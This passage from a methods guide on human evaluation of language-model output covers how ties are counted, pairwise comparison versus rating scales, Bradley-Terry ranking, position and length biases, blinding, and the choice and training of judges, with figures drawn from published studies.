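### Three ways of counting

Suppose a system has 45 wins, 20 ties and 35 losses.

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kept in the total | 45 / 100 | 45% |
| Dropped | 45 / 80 | 56% |
| Halved | (45 + 10) / 100 | 55% |

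The system won more often than it lost, but its 45% win rate looks like a defeat because keeping ties in the total amounts to counting them as losses. The opponent's win rate on the same basis is only 35%. In Qin and colleagues' table, the best system never reaches 50% when ties are included, even against the machines it clearly beat.

Dropping ties and halving them always put the same system ahead. With W wins, T ties and L losses, the preference margin is (W − L) / 2(W + L) if ties are dropped and (W − L) / 2(W + T + L) if they are halved. The numerator is the same, so halving multiplies the margin by the share of judgements that were decisive. In the example, this reduces the margin from 6.25 points to 6.25 × 0.8 = 5 points.

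The more ties there are, the more the win rate depends on how they are counted. In the DialogBERT study, DialoGPT had 8% wins, 43% ties and 49% losses on human-likeness. Its win rate is 8% if ties stay in the total, 14% if they are dropped and 29.5% if each counts as half a win. All three are far below 50%, but a reader who saw 8% in one paper and 29.5% in another might think that the model had improved.

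The treatment of ties also changes the margin across many comparisons. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, one pair of models in ten had a margin below 13.3 points when ties were dropped, below 10.5 when ties were split evenly between the two models, and below 9.3 when every tie counted against the same model in the pair. Smaller margins take more judgements to detect. Papers that print the numbers of wins, losses and ties let readers work out whichever rate they need and rerun significance tests or agreement measures that treat ties differently.

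### Should judges have to choose?

Food scientists have long used paired tests, but they disagree on whether judges must pick one product. *Trends and Directions of Preference Elicitation and Assessment in Food Science* describes the paired test as a forced choice between two products. *Sensory Analysis and Consumer Research in New Meat Products Development* recommends adding a "no preference" answer because it makes the results easier to interpret.

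One argument for forcing a choice is that ties let judges avoid effort. Another is that the tie rate depends too much on judges' personal habits, as the French and Hindi figures suggest. Forcing a choice also makes every judgement count towards one side, and judges who feel they are guessing may still pick the better text more than half the time.

How much forcing a choice gains depends on whether that last point is true. If the judges who gave the 20 ties in the example had to choose and guessed at random, they would split about 10 to 10, and the result would be 55 to 45 on average. Counting each tie as half a win for each system gives the same result without the random variation. If the judges instead picked the better system 60% of the time, the average result would be 57 to 43, and forcing a choice would recover information that is lost when they can answer "tie".

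But undecided judges might pick whichever text came first instead of guessing at random. If the better system's text always came first, the result would be 65 to 35, and if it always came second, 45 to 55. Randomizing the order would bring the average back to 55 to 45.

Forcing judges to choose also hides indifference. A 50–50 result could mean that nobody saw any difference, or that half the judges strongly preferred one text and half the other. This distinction may not matter to a company deciding which of two models to release, but it does matter to one deciding whether users would notice a change.

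A possible compromise is to allow ties, then ask judges who choose a tie which text they would pick if they had to. The first answer shows how often judges saw no difference, and the second shows whether those who chose a tie still lean toward one text. An "I cannot judge this" answer should be separate from both.

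## Is comparing two texts more reliable than rating each one?

A judge can rate one text at a time, say from 1 to 5, instead of picking the better of two. Researchers then average the ratings for each system. In most experiments that tried both methods, judges agreed somewhat more when comparing texts than when rating them. But some of those experiments collected more data for comparisons than for ratings. Part of the benefit seems to come from seeing the texts side by side, which judges can also do when rating.

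### The case for comparing

To rate texts fairly, a judge has to apply the same idea of what a 3 or a 4 means to every text. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, argue that comparing is easier because the judge only has to decide between two texts.

One study covered 3,608 conversations about films between Amazon Alexa users and a chatbot. Users gave 44% of the conversations the top rating of 5, but an expert who rated 50 of these gave 27 of them a 4 or less. Two researchers also compared about 400 pairs of conversations. When the users' ratings of a pair differed by one point, the researchers preferred the lower-rated conversation 45% of the time. When the ratings differed by four points, this fell to 16%. So a one-point gap barely predicted which conversation the researchers would prefer, although the users and the researchers may simply have had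 different tastes.

Averaging ratings across judges also assumes that they all use the scale the same way. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of paintings, one judge's average rating was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of ratings at the ends of the scale ranged from 10% to 81% across judges. Personal habits also affected comparisons, since some judges never called a tie and one did so in 25.7% of cases.

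Ratings can also drift over time. Smith and colleagues found that their chatbots' ratings depended heavily on the day they collected them, perhaps because different crowd workers were available, so they had to test all the models at once. In a comparison, the same person judges both systems at the same time.

### Three matched pairs of experiments

Belz and Kow (2010), in *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation*, tested rating and comparison on three kinds of text. In the rating version, judges saw one text at a time. In the comparison version, they saw two and moved a slider towards the better one, moving it further if their preference was stronger.

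- **Wikipedia introductions.** Ten sources, including the original articles, differed in how they referred to people, for example by name or by pronoun. Ten students made 300 ratings, and ten others compared texts with the originals 300 times.
- **Weather forecasts.** There were 11 sources and 22 forecast dates. University staff made 484 ratings, and students made 1,210 comparisons.
- **Descriptions of furniture and faces.** These were short phrases such as "the small blue fan", from eight sources. Eight students made 896 ratings, and 28 made 3,136 comparisons.

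The table shows how many pairs of sources differed significantly and how similarly the judges ranked the sources. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, measures that similarity.

| Text and quality | Significant differences: ratings | Significant differences: comparisons | W: ratings | W: comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, clarity | 19 of 45 | 26 of 45 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Wikipedia, fluency | 27 of 45 | 24 of 45 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
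| Forecasts, clarity | 24 of 55 | 34 of 55 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Forecasts, fluency | 23 of 55 | 32 of 55 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Descriptions, clarity | 7 of 28 | 19 of 28 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Descriptions, fluency | 15 of 28 | 22 of 28 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Comparing looks clearly better here, but it also used more data. In the forecast experiment, each judge saw each source twice when rating and ten times when comparing. For the descriptions, the figures were 14 and 28. More data makes significant differences easier to find and makes each judge's ranking more stable, so extra ratings would probably have produced some of the same gains.

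In the Wikipedia experiment, the only one with equal numbers, comparing texts helped with clarity but did slightly worse on fluency. Judges also became more consistent with themselves on clarity. Belz and Kow suggest that the fluency results were worse partly because judges compared each text only with the original article. They also think clarity was harder to judge in a single text, which would explain why comparing helped there.

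People can use the same scale differently. When judges rated the descriptions on an unnumbered slider, their ratings depended more on the judge than on the source of the phrase. On fluency, though, these judges still agreed on how to rank the sources about as much as judges who compared phrases in pairs. Researchers can remove some of the differences in how judges use the scale by rescaling each judge's ratings to the same average and spread.

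### Side by side, with or without a winner

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same three professional translators judge each item in three ways. They marked and classified errors in one translation at a time, did the same with two translations side by side, and rated which of two translations was better on a five-step scale. The study covered ten pairs of systems chosen to be close in quality. Agreement here is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

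| | Errors marked, one translation | Errors marked, side by side | Better one chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| Ties, English to German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |
| System pairs with a significant difference (p < 0.05) | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

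Choosing a winner barely improved agreement. Marking errors side by side improved it more, especially in German, probably because translators treated the two texts more consistently. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators marked it identically 67% of the time if they saw the translations together, but only 24% of the time if they saw them separately. A translator who misses the error in one translation records a difference that doesn't exist, which may be why separate marking produced so few ties.

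All three methods favoured the same system in nine of the ten pairs, and the one reversal was not statistically significant. Choosing a winner cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time, so it is reasonable when the only question is which system is better. One weakness is that the marking of single translations took place in 2023 and the rest in 2024.

Judges can also rate texts that are shown together. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) showed judges several translations of the same document and had them mark errors and score each translation from 0% to 100%. In a test with 12 models translating from English to Japanese, scoring them together took less time and produced less noise than scoring translations separately.

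### Faster, but perhaps because of length

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, tested both methods with 51 lawyers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents for 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. For each task, a lawyer either scored three documents against a detailed checklist or compared them in pairs. Lawyers comparing pairs preferred the document of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. Checklist scores ranked that document higher 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half. Comparing was also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes per pair against 4.7 minutes per checklist, even though a pair contains twice as much text.

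That speed is a little suspicious, because a lawyer could have just picked the longer document, which was usually the better one. To check this, the researchers regenerated the weaker document in some pairs to make it the longer one, and collected 300 more comparisons. In the original comparisons, lawyers preferred the better document more often than the 50% expected by chance, and the researchers estimate that about 66% of that excess was associated with length.

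If that share holds for the whole study, comparisons would favour the better document about 56% of the time without the effect of length, close to the checklist's 54%. Length may have affected the checklist scores too, and a longer legal document may really be more thorough. The study tested only one set of checklists, so a simple rating from 1 to 5 might have done better or worse.

### When the two methods disagree

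A coarse scale can hide differences that a comparison would reveal. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), judges rated two answers for helpfulness on a five-point scale and then said which was better. When the two helpfulness ratings were equal, the combined preference still favoured one answer in 45.5% of cases. The judges saw both answers while rating, so they could have rated them differently.

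This is weaker evidence for comparing than it sounds, because the method made a clear preference likely even without a real difference. Judges could not call a tie, and the researchers averaged only the three most similar answers out of three to five. If judges saw no difference and chose "slightly better" for one side at random, three judges would all pick the same side a quarter of the time, and at least three out of five always would. The study also found a small lean towards the second answer, which could add to this effect.

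Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and comparisons separately for 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. They turned the ratings into preferences by taking the higher-rated answer as the winner. The two methods gave the same result in only 40.6% of cases. In most of the mismatches, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The methods picked opposite winners in 14.2% of all cases. When both produced a winner, they agreed about two-thirds of the time.

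Some of this is ordinary disagreement, since judges who all compared the same pairs also often disagreed. But the choice of method also affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues built two improved versions of Alpaca, each of which generated 64 answers and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest. One scoring model was trained on ratings and the other on comparisons. When people compared the answers with those of a fixed opponent, the version using the comparison-trained model was well ahead, with a win rate 11.2 percentage points above plain Alpaca's, while the other version gained 5.3 points. When people rated the answers, the two versions were about level, with gains of 4.3 and 5 points respectively.

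### How averaged ratings can mislead

*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) shows that averaging ratings can reverse a judge's preference between two systems. This can happen when a judge has a precise opinion of each text between 0 and 5 but must report a whole number and always rounds up.

| | X: opinion | X: rating | Y: opinion | Y: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
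| First prompt | 2.9 | 3 | 2.1 | 3 |
| Second prompt | 2.9 | 3 | 3.1 | 4 |
| Average | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

The judge thinks X is better on average, but Y gets the higher average rating. Comparing the texts wouldn't have found the better system here either, because each system wins one prompt. Rounding can reverse the order only when the real averages are less than one step apart, which is common when a new system is a small improvement on an old one. Over many varied texts, rounding should affect both systems about equally, so reversals are probably rarer than the example might suggest.

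Another problem is that judges use the scale differently. Suppose one judge gives X a 5 and Y a 1, while two others each give X a 3 and Y a 4. X has the higher average, 3.7 against 3.0, although two of the three judges prefer Y. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether the first judge feels more strongly or just tends to use extreme numbers.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose asking judges about whole systems. After reading five stories from each system, judges estimate the chance that one writes better than the other. In a test with 90 crowd workers, this method produced all five results the researchers expected for human writers and four sizes of GPT-3, an older language model, while ratings produced two. The ratings put the four model sizes in the expected order, but two of the gaps weren't statistically significant.

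### What comparisons miss

A judge can prefer one text without liking either, so a system can win 80% of comparisons just because its opponent is terrible. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also point out that a system may win most comparisons but occasionally fail catastrophically. If it writes slightly better answers than its opponent 90% of the time and dangerous ones the other 10%, its win rate can be 90%. Ratings can show such failures if researchers look at the lowest ratings as well as the average.

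Putting texts side by side can also exaggerate trivial differences. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) makes this point about LLM judges, which may focus on tone or style when they compare.

Smith and colleagues found no method that was best for every pair of chatbots. The table shows how often judges preferred the standard version of BlenderBot to three others. For the last column, the researchers drew ratings at random and counted how often the standard version's were higher.

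| Opponent | Replies compared at each turn | Whole conversations compared | Conversations rated 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model with no minimum reply length | 74% | 77% | 58% |
| Much smaller model | 49% | 56% | 60% |
| Model without special dialogue training | 93% | 70% | 71% |

Comparing whole conversations did best when the models differed in reply length, perhaps because the difference was easy to see side by side. Comparing individual replies did best against the model without dialogue training, whose replies often made little sense in context. Ratings did best when the models differed in size. These conclusions come from only three pairs of models, and they assume that the standard version really was better, so a higher figure means a more sensitive method.

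Popp, Keck and colleagues (2025), in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, tried six evaluation methods at the German research organisation Fraunhofer: written feedback, spoken feedback, paired comparison, rating on a five-point scale, answering yes or no about each quality, and picking the best and worst of four texts. Five people used each of the last four methods on texts from four language models.

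GPT-4 came first overall under every method, and Mistral-7B came last. Luminous Base came second and Llama-2-70B third in the paired comparison, but their order was reversed under the other three methods. The order also varied with the quality being judged, with Llama last on comprehensibility in the paired comparison. With only five people per method, these differences may be due to chance, and Popp and colleagues acknowledge that their study is too small to compare the models.

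### The cost of many pairs

Comparing was also the slowest method in the Fraunhofer study. Participants took 61 minutes on average to compare the texts and 26 to rate them. Each comparison took less time than a rating, about 2.2 minutes against 3.3, but eight texts make 28 pairs. Three of the five participants found comparing tedious or exhausting, and some began to skim. Popp and colleagues estimated that a large enough study of the four models would cost €3,673 with comparisons and €169 with ratings. The exact figures are not very reliable because they are based on the same few participants.

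Comparing k systems in pairs takes k(k − 1)/2 comparisons per item, which is 10 for five systems and 66 for 12. With five systems, 200 items and three judges, comparing every pair takes 6,000 judgements, while rating each text separately takes 3,000.

Researchers can save work by comparing every system with the same opponent, as Belz and Kow did with the Wikipedia texts, or by testing only selected pairs. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) proposes having judges rank small groups of texts. Ranking four texts gives six pairwise comparisons, though a judge may find it harder than choosing between two.

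### Turning pairs into a ranking

The DialoGPT study had six systems, counting the human replies, but tested only six of the 15 possible pairs. The *Bradley-Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, can combine such results into one ranking. It gives each system a positive number, its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b).

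Many papers use the logarithms of the strengths instead. If these are x and y, the same probability is 1 / (1 + e^−(x − y)), which depends only on the difference between the two scores.

A computer finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Suppose judges make 30 decisive judgements about each pair of three systems. Strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit these results exactly:

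| Pair | Observed wins | Model's win rate for the first system |
|---|---|---|
| A vs B | 20 to 10 | 4 / (4 + 2) = 67% |
| B vs C | 20 to 10 | 2 / (2 + 1) = 67% |
| A vs C | 24 to 6 | 4 / (4 + 1) = 80% |

Only the ratios matter, so strengths of 8, 4 and 2 would mean the same thing. The model can also predict the result for a pair that nobody tested. If A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 2 to 1, A should beat C by 4 to 1.

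The DialoGPT results allow a check of this rule. On human-likeness, the MMI variant beat the human replies by 2,978 to 2,781, and the human replies beat the plain model by 3,021 to 2,716. Multiplying the two ratios gives a predicted win rate of 54.4% for the MMI variant against the plain model, fairly close to the actual 56.6%. The same calculation gives human replies a predicted win rate of about 81% against PersonalityChat, but the team did not run that comparison.

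The model can also score individual texts. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) fitted it to people's choices about which of two statements expressed more fear of immigration.

The basic model has no place for ties. Besides dropping or halving them, researchers can use an extension that the statistician Roger Davidson published in 1970. It adds a number v for how readily judges call ties:

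P(tie) = v√(ab) / (a + b + v√(ab)).

The probability that A wins is a divided by the same denominator. With v = 0.5, two equally strong systems tie 20% of the time, and two systems with strengths of 4 and 1 tie 17% of the time. The formula assumes that ties are most common between equally strong systems. One of the analyses of Chatbot Arena votes described earlier found this pattern, but the other found hardly any sign of it.

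### Circular preferences

Bradley-Terry assumes that the systems can be placed on a single line from worst to best. This fails if people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which can happen even when each judge is consistent. Suppose one judge ranks the systems A, B, C from best to worst, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

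If each of these preferences is 60 to 40, every system wins 100 of its 200 judgements. Bradley-Terry then gives all three systems the same strength and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, so its results don't show the three real preferences.

A less even circle produces a ranking that looks normal but is partly wrong. Suppose A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 70 to 30, and C beats A by 55 to 45. The model ranks them A, B, C and predicts that A will beat C about 60% of the time, although A lost to C. Averaged ratings can't be circular, but only because they put every system on a single scale from the start.

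Researchers can check for this problem by comparing the model's prediction for each pair with the observed result. Readers can do the same if the paper reports the results for every pair as well as the final ranking.

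## What besides quality can sway a judge, and what does random order fix?

Judges may prefer a text because it comes first, because it is longer, or because it sounds sure of itself. Researchers can cancel out the effect of position by varying the order. This doesn't remove the effects of length or tone, because a text keeps both in either position.

### A false lead from a fixed order

*Position bias* is a tendency to choose a text because of where or when it appears. Suppose systems A and B write equally good texts, and judges choose the first text 53% of the time. If A's text always comes first, A wins 53 to 47 because of position alone. If a coin flip decides the order for each judgement, A gains three points when it comes first and loses three when it comes second, so its expected win rate is 50%. A three-point shift can matter, since DialoGPT lost to human replies on human-likeness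 by a margin of only 2.7 points.

Random order does not recover the judgements that position decided. If judges pick the first text regardless of quality on 20% of pairs and prefer A on 70% of the rest, random order gives A a win rate of 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%. A still comes out ahead, but its win rate is closer to 50% than it should be. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, describes the same shrinkage in a set of comparisons by LLM judges.

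### Three ways to vary the order

The simplest method is to draw a new random order for every judgement. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) describes a study that did this at every turn of a conversation. Chance can still leave the order unbalanced, but this rarely does much harm. If A comes first in 112 of 200 judgements, the 53% lean toward the first answer raises A's expected win rate only from 50% to 50.4%.

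Researchers can also randomise the order once per item, as Zhang and colleagues did in *Too Good to Be Real?*. If several judges then see the item in the same order, position biases them all toward the same text, so they may agree a little more often.

Exact counterbalancing ensures that each system comes first equally often. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 models in ten Indian languages and arranged the pairs so that each model supplied response A as often as response B. It is still best to choose at random which items get which order, because otherwise the items where one system comes first could be easier, or could be the ones that judges reach before they get tired.

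Presenting every pair in both orders balances the order within each item and shows how often the winner changes. However, it can double the number of judgements, and a judge who sees both versions may remember the earlier answer. Giving the two orders to different people avoids the memory problem, but then a changed winner may only mean that those people disagree. Watts and colleagues repeated only 10% of their pairs in reverse, which gave them about 2,000 checks.

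Even with a single judge, picking a different winner after the order is swapped does not prove position bias. A judge who guesses every time will pick the first text in both orders on about a quarter of pairs, and the second text in both orders on another quarter. Position bias makes one of those shares larger than the other. Repeating a few pairs in the same order would show how often judges change their minds without a swap.

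### The order of items and questions

Randomising the order of the two texts within an item doesn't change the order of the items. Smith and colleagues note that the first model a judge evaluates can influence later ratings, and judges also learn and tire as they work. If each judge gets the items in a different random order, these effects won't always fall on the same items.

Question order is less likely to create a false winner, because judges answer the same questions about both systems. It can still add to the halo effect, because a judge's answer to one question can influence their answer to the next. Zhang and colleagues put their questions about human-likeness and preference on one page and told judges to treat them separately. Such an instruction may help, and researchers could check whether it worked by varying the question order.

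### What to record

Researchers can estimate position bias afterwards only if they know the order behind each answer. A useful record of a judgement contains:

- the item and the judge
- which system's text came first, or on the left
- the item's place in the judge's session, and the order of the questions
- the answer as the judge gave it, including ties.

Suppose A wins 58% of decisive judgements when its text comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average, 54%, estimates A's win rate without position bias, and half the gap, 4 points, estimates the bias.

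With many systems, it is easier to add a position term to the Bradley-Terry model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = x − y + b·z.

Here p is the probability that A wins, x and y are the two systems' scores on the logarithmic scale, and z is 1 if A comes first and −1 if it comes second. In the example, x − y and b are both about 0.16. Setting z to 0 gives A a win rate of 54%.

Żatuchin recommends recording the position in every trial for this reason. The LLM study kept totals for each item, and only some of its runs included a count of how often the judge chose the first text.

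### How large is the effect in people?

In HelpSteer2-Preference, judges preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Among tasks with an overall preference, the second answer won 53% of the time.

Wang and colleagues suggest that judges may have favoured the answer they read last, or that stronger models may have supplied more of the second answers. Most of the difference came from slight preferences, where the second answer led 18.5% to 14.8%. That would fit a bias that matters mainly when two texts are close in quality. The judges' separate helpfulness ratings also favoured the second answer in 39.3% of tasks and the first in 33.9%. These ratings can't settle which explanation is right. Better answers should get higher ratings, but the judges could see both answers while rating, so order may have affected the ratings too.

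The PRIMEAPE figures appear to show a larger position bias in the opposite direction. Judges chose answer A in 58% to 64% of decisive judgements on every criterion except safety. But Mikhailov and colleagues do not report how they decided which answer would be A. If the better models were A more often, judges could have produced these figures without any position bias. The team has released the data, so readers can at least count how often each model was A.

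In PARIKSHA, each model's text appeared as A as often as B, so any overall preference for A or B should come from the judges. Watts and colleagues found no particular preference. When they reversed a pair, the human verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average. Three people judged each pair and the study generally used their majority vote, so individual judges may have been less consistent. Some of the models also wrote poor text in the languages tested, which would have made many choices easy.

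*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that human judges chose the same position in both orders on 20% of pairs, counting only the position for which this happened more often. Random guessing would give about 25%, so there is no sign of a strong pull to one side. But when both positions are counted, the winner changed with the order on between 20% and 40% of pairs, which suggests a lot of guessing.

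The effect can be far larger in LLM judges. Across 27 runs that Żatuchin examined, the share of choices that went to the first text ranged from 11% to 92%.

It seems plausible that human judges favor the answer in one position by a few points, and which position they favor may vary from study to study. Randomizing the order takes almost no effort, so there is little reason not to do it.

### Hiding which system wrote the text

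Judges who know that a text comes from a famous company, or from the team that is paying them, may let that sway them. *Blinding* means hiding where a text comes from. *RankGen* (2022), which presents a method for improving generated text, hid the model names and shuffled the order. It also hired no computer science researchers as judges, so that no judge would know about the project.

Blinding should also hide other people's opinions from judges. Koo and colleagues showed judges a made-up statistic, such as "85% of people thought this system was better", and judges sided with it in 47% of cases. When the added sentence was irrelevant, such as a remark that a system likes to eat oranges and apples, judges chose the system it mentioned in 35% of cases. Koo and colleagues compare both figures with a random-choice baseline of 25%, which seems too low. It appears to require judges to choose the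 mentioned system in both orders, and a consistent judge who ignored the statistic would do that about half the time. The 12-point gap between the two figures is better evidence that the statistic had an effect.

Hiding system names does little if judges can recognise a system from its text. In the Norwegian part of PRIMEAPE, GPT-4o-mini's answers averaged 395 words and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's averaged 137. A judge who saw several of these answers could soon learn to tell the two models apart without knowing their names. Bullet points, repeated openings and stock phrases can also make a system recognisable. Researchers can ask judges at the end whether they recognised any system, and check whether those who did chose differently from the rest.

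In live comparisons, response speed can also sway a judge. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), people rated answers that took 9 to 20 seconds as more thoughtful than answers that took 2 seconds. This study used ratings, but a slower system might gain the same advantage in a comparison. Showing both answers together once both are ready hides the difference in speed.

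### Length

Random order does not change any preference judges have for longer answers. If one system always writes longer answers, they are longer whether they appear first or second.

People choose longer answers somewhat more often, though the size of the effect varies a lot. Koo and colleagues found that judges chose the longer answer 52% of the time. In PARIKSHA, longer answers had a slight advantage that grew with the difference in length. It shrank once the difference passed 100 words, perhaps because very long answers in the languages tested tended to contain gibberish.

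Mikhailov and colleagues found a larger effect. Their judges favoured the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons, with each tie counted as half. The figure was 67.8% for overall quality and only 51.0% for safety, where nearly all comparisons were ties.

Judges may favour longer answers for reasons other than length. In the Hindi part of PRIMEAPE, judges favoured the longer answer 86.7% of the time on overall quality. GPT-4o-mini wrote by far the longest Hindi answers, averaging 298 words against 120 to 207 for the other four models. If judges liked its answers for some other reason, longer answers would have won often even if nobody cared about length. A longer answer may also contain an explanation or warning that the user needed.

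To separate length from content, researchers have to change one and keep the other fixed. The JudgmentBench team came close by rewriting the weaker legal documents to be longer than the stronger ones. Judges may also ignore extra content if the question gives them no reason to value it. In a small study in *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), 15 listeners compared speech clips for naturalness and sound quality. They chose the clips with richer content no more often than chance, although LLM judges consistently preferred those clips.

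### Style, confidence and flattery

Watts and colleagues read some of their results and noticed that people preferred answers with good formatting, everyday language and examples. This is only an impression from a few cases, and examples affect an answer's content as well as its style.

Rewording a text is a better test, because most of the content should stay the same. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people compared scientific texts with versions reworded by a language model. They tended to find the reworded versions clearer and more exciting. They were divided on trustworthiness and authenticity, with some strongly favouring the human originals and others the reworded texts. The preference for clarity is not necessarily a bias, since clear wording is part of writing well.

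A preference for confidence is harder to defend. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested answers that language models had written with varying assertiveness and complexity. People preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness also affected how many factual errors they thought the answers contained. So asking judges a separate question about truthfulness may not protect a study, because a confident tone can influence that answer too. The paper suggests using trained judges with an incentive to be careful, or combining several judges' answers in a way that allows for their differences. Neither is certain to help, since the same tone can mislead several judges at once.

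The effect of flattery depends on who is judging. An answer that praises a user's poem may please the user but not a hired judge. An answer that accepts a user's mistaken belief may win with that user and lose with someone who checks the facts. A study with hired judges could therefore miss much of the effect, while one with real users could reward flattery. A study can test for the effect by including prompts that state a false belief and pairing an answer that accepts the belief against one that politely corrects it.

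### Matching and adjusting

One way to limit the influence of length is to make the texts similarly long from the start. For *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025), researchers told three language models to keep their replies concise so that they would be about as long as the human ones. Then 156 people chose between human and model replies, shown in random order. The length instruction makes the comparison fairer in one respect, but ordinary users may never give the models such an instruction. Keeping only pairs that happen to be similar in length avoids that problem, but those pairs may not be typical.

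The other remedy is to adjust the results for length. Suppose A's text is longer in 80% of pairs, and A wins 65% of those and 50% of the rest. Its overall win rate is 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 50% = 62%. If each system had the longer text equally often, A's win rate would be (65% + 50%) / 2 = 57.5% at the same rates. With more varied data, researchers can add the difference in length to the Bradley-Terry model, just as they can add position.

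Whether 57.5% is the better figure depends on why the longer texts won. If judges favored length itself, the adjustment removes an error. If the longer texts were more complete, the adjustment wrongly discounts a real advantage of A's. The win rate alone cannot show which happened. The adjustment also becomes unreliable when one system's texts are nearly always longer, because the few exceptions may be unusual in other ways. Reporting both figures lets readers see how much of a lead depends on length. Position does not raise this problem, because being shown first is not part of a text's quality.

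## Who should the judges be, and how are they screened?

The choice of judges depends on the question. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine can say which answer was easier to follow, but may not notice that one of them gives the wrong dose. Researchers mostly choose from five groups:

- **Crowd workers** do short paid tasks through websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. They are quick to hire and can judge simple qualities such as fluency. According to a survey of evaluation methods, *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), they find it very hard to judge whether a text is useful or repeats itself.
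- **Trained judges** study guidelines, practise, and then work through many items. They cost more and take longer to find.
- **Subject experts**, such as lawyers or teachers, can catch errors that other people miss. But van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019), in *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, warn that experts bring their own opinions and predict ordinary readers' judgements only to a limited extent. They favour large groups of readers over a few experts.
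- **Intended users** know what they wanted from an answer, though flattery may win them over.
- **The researchers themselves** understand the criteria best, but they may recognise their own system and want it to win. Their time isn't free either. For Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, 12 academics, including some of the team, recorded how 41 papers had used human judges and annotators. This took about €6,300 of staff time, or roughly €150 per paper.

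### Crowd workers and teachers read the same stories

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer had crowd workers and English teachers rate 200 stories by Reddit users and 200 by GPT-2, a 2019 model whose output often strayed from the prompt (*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, 2021). Three judges rated each story from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The table shows how much higher the human stories' average rating was than GPT-2's.

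| Judges | Coherence | Relevance | Likability | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, one story at a time | 0.10 to 0.29 | 0.02 to 0.27 | −0.05 to 0.31 | −0.08 to 0.06 |
| Crowd workers, both stories together | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | 0.65 | 1.28 | 0.73 | −0.06 |

The first row has ranges because different workers rated the human stories on three different days. On the least favourable day for each quality, the workers rated the Reddit users' stories about the same as GPT-2's, or slightly lower.

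When workers saw both stories together, they found a gap between the human and GPT-2 stories about two-thirds as large as the one teachers found, on every quality except grammar, where GPT-2 was as good as the humans. This is encouraging for pairwise evaluation, where judges always see two texts.

Expertise may explain only part of the teachers' advantage. The same three teachers rated both sets of stories, a week apart, while different crowd workers rated each set. The teachers also said they needed 10 to 20 stories to get used to the scale, and most crowd workers rated only one or two.

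Having three judges evaluate each of 200 stories cost $144 with crowd workers, $187.50 with teachers from the researchers' own networks, and $262.50 with teachers from the freelance site Upwork. These totals equal 24, 31 and 44 cents per story per judge. At these prices there is little reason to prefer crowd workers for judging stories, although lawyers or doctors would cost far more than these teachers.

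### What a little training does

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* by Clark, August and colleagues (2021), 780 untrained crowd workers each read five texts and guessed whether a person or a machine had written each one. They were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time, no better than chance, when it was GPT-3.

Another 1,170 workers got one of three short kinds of training before judging GPT-3's texts:

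| Training | Pay per worker | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.25 | 50% |
| Written advice on what to look for | $1.25 | 52% |
| Three practice texts, with answers and explanations | $1.75 | 55% |
| Three practice pairs, with answers and explanations | $2.25 | 53% |

Only the practice texts brought a statistically significant improvement, and it was small. They had a larger effect on what judges paid attention to. In samples of the judges' written comments, the share of remarks about content rose from 25% to 50%, while remarks about spelling, grammar and style became less common. This shift could matter more in a study of quality than in one where judges guess a text's origin.

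Longer training may work better. Clark and colleagues cite an earlier study in which trained judges recognised GPT-2's writing 71.4% of the time, but the study's design was too different for a direct comparison.

### Screening, step by step

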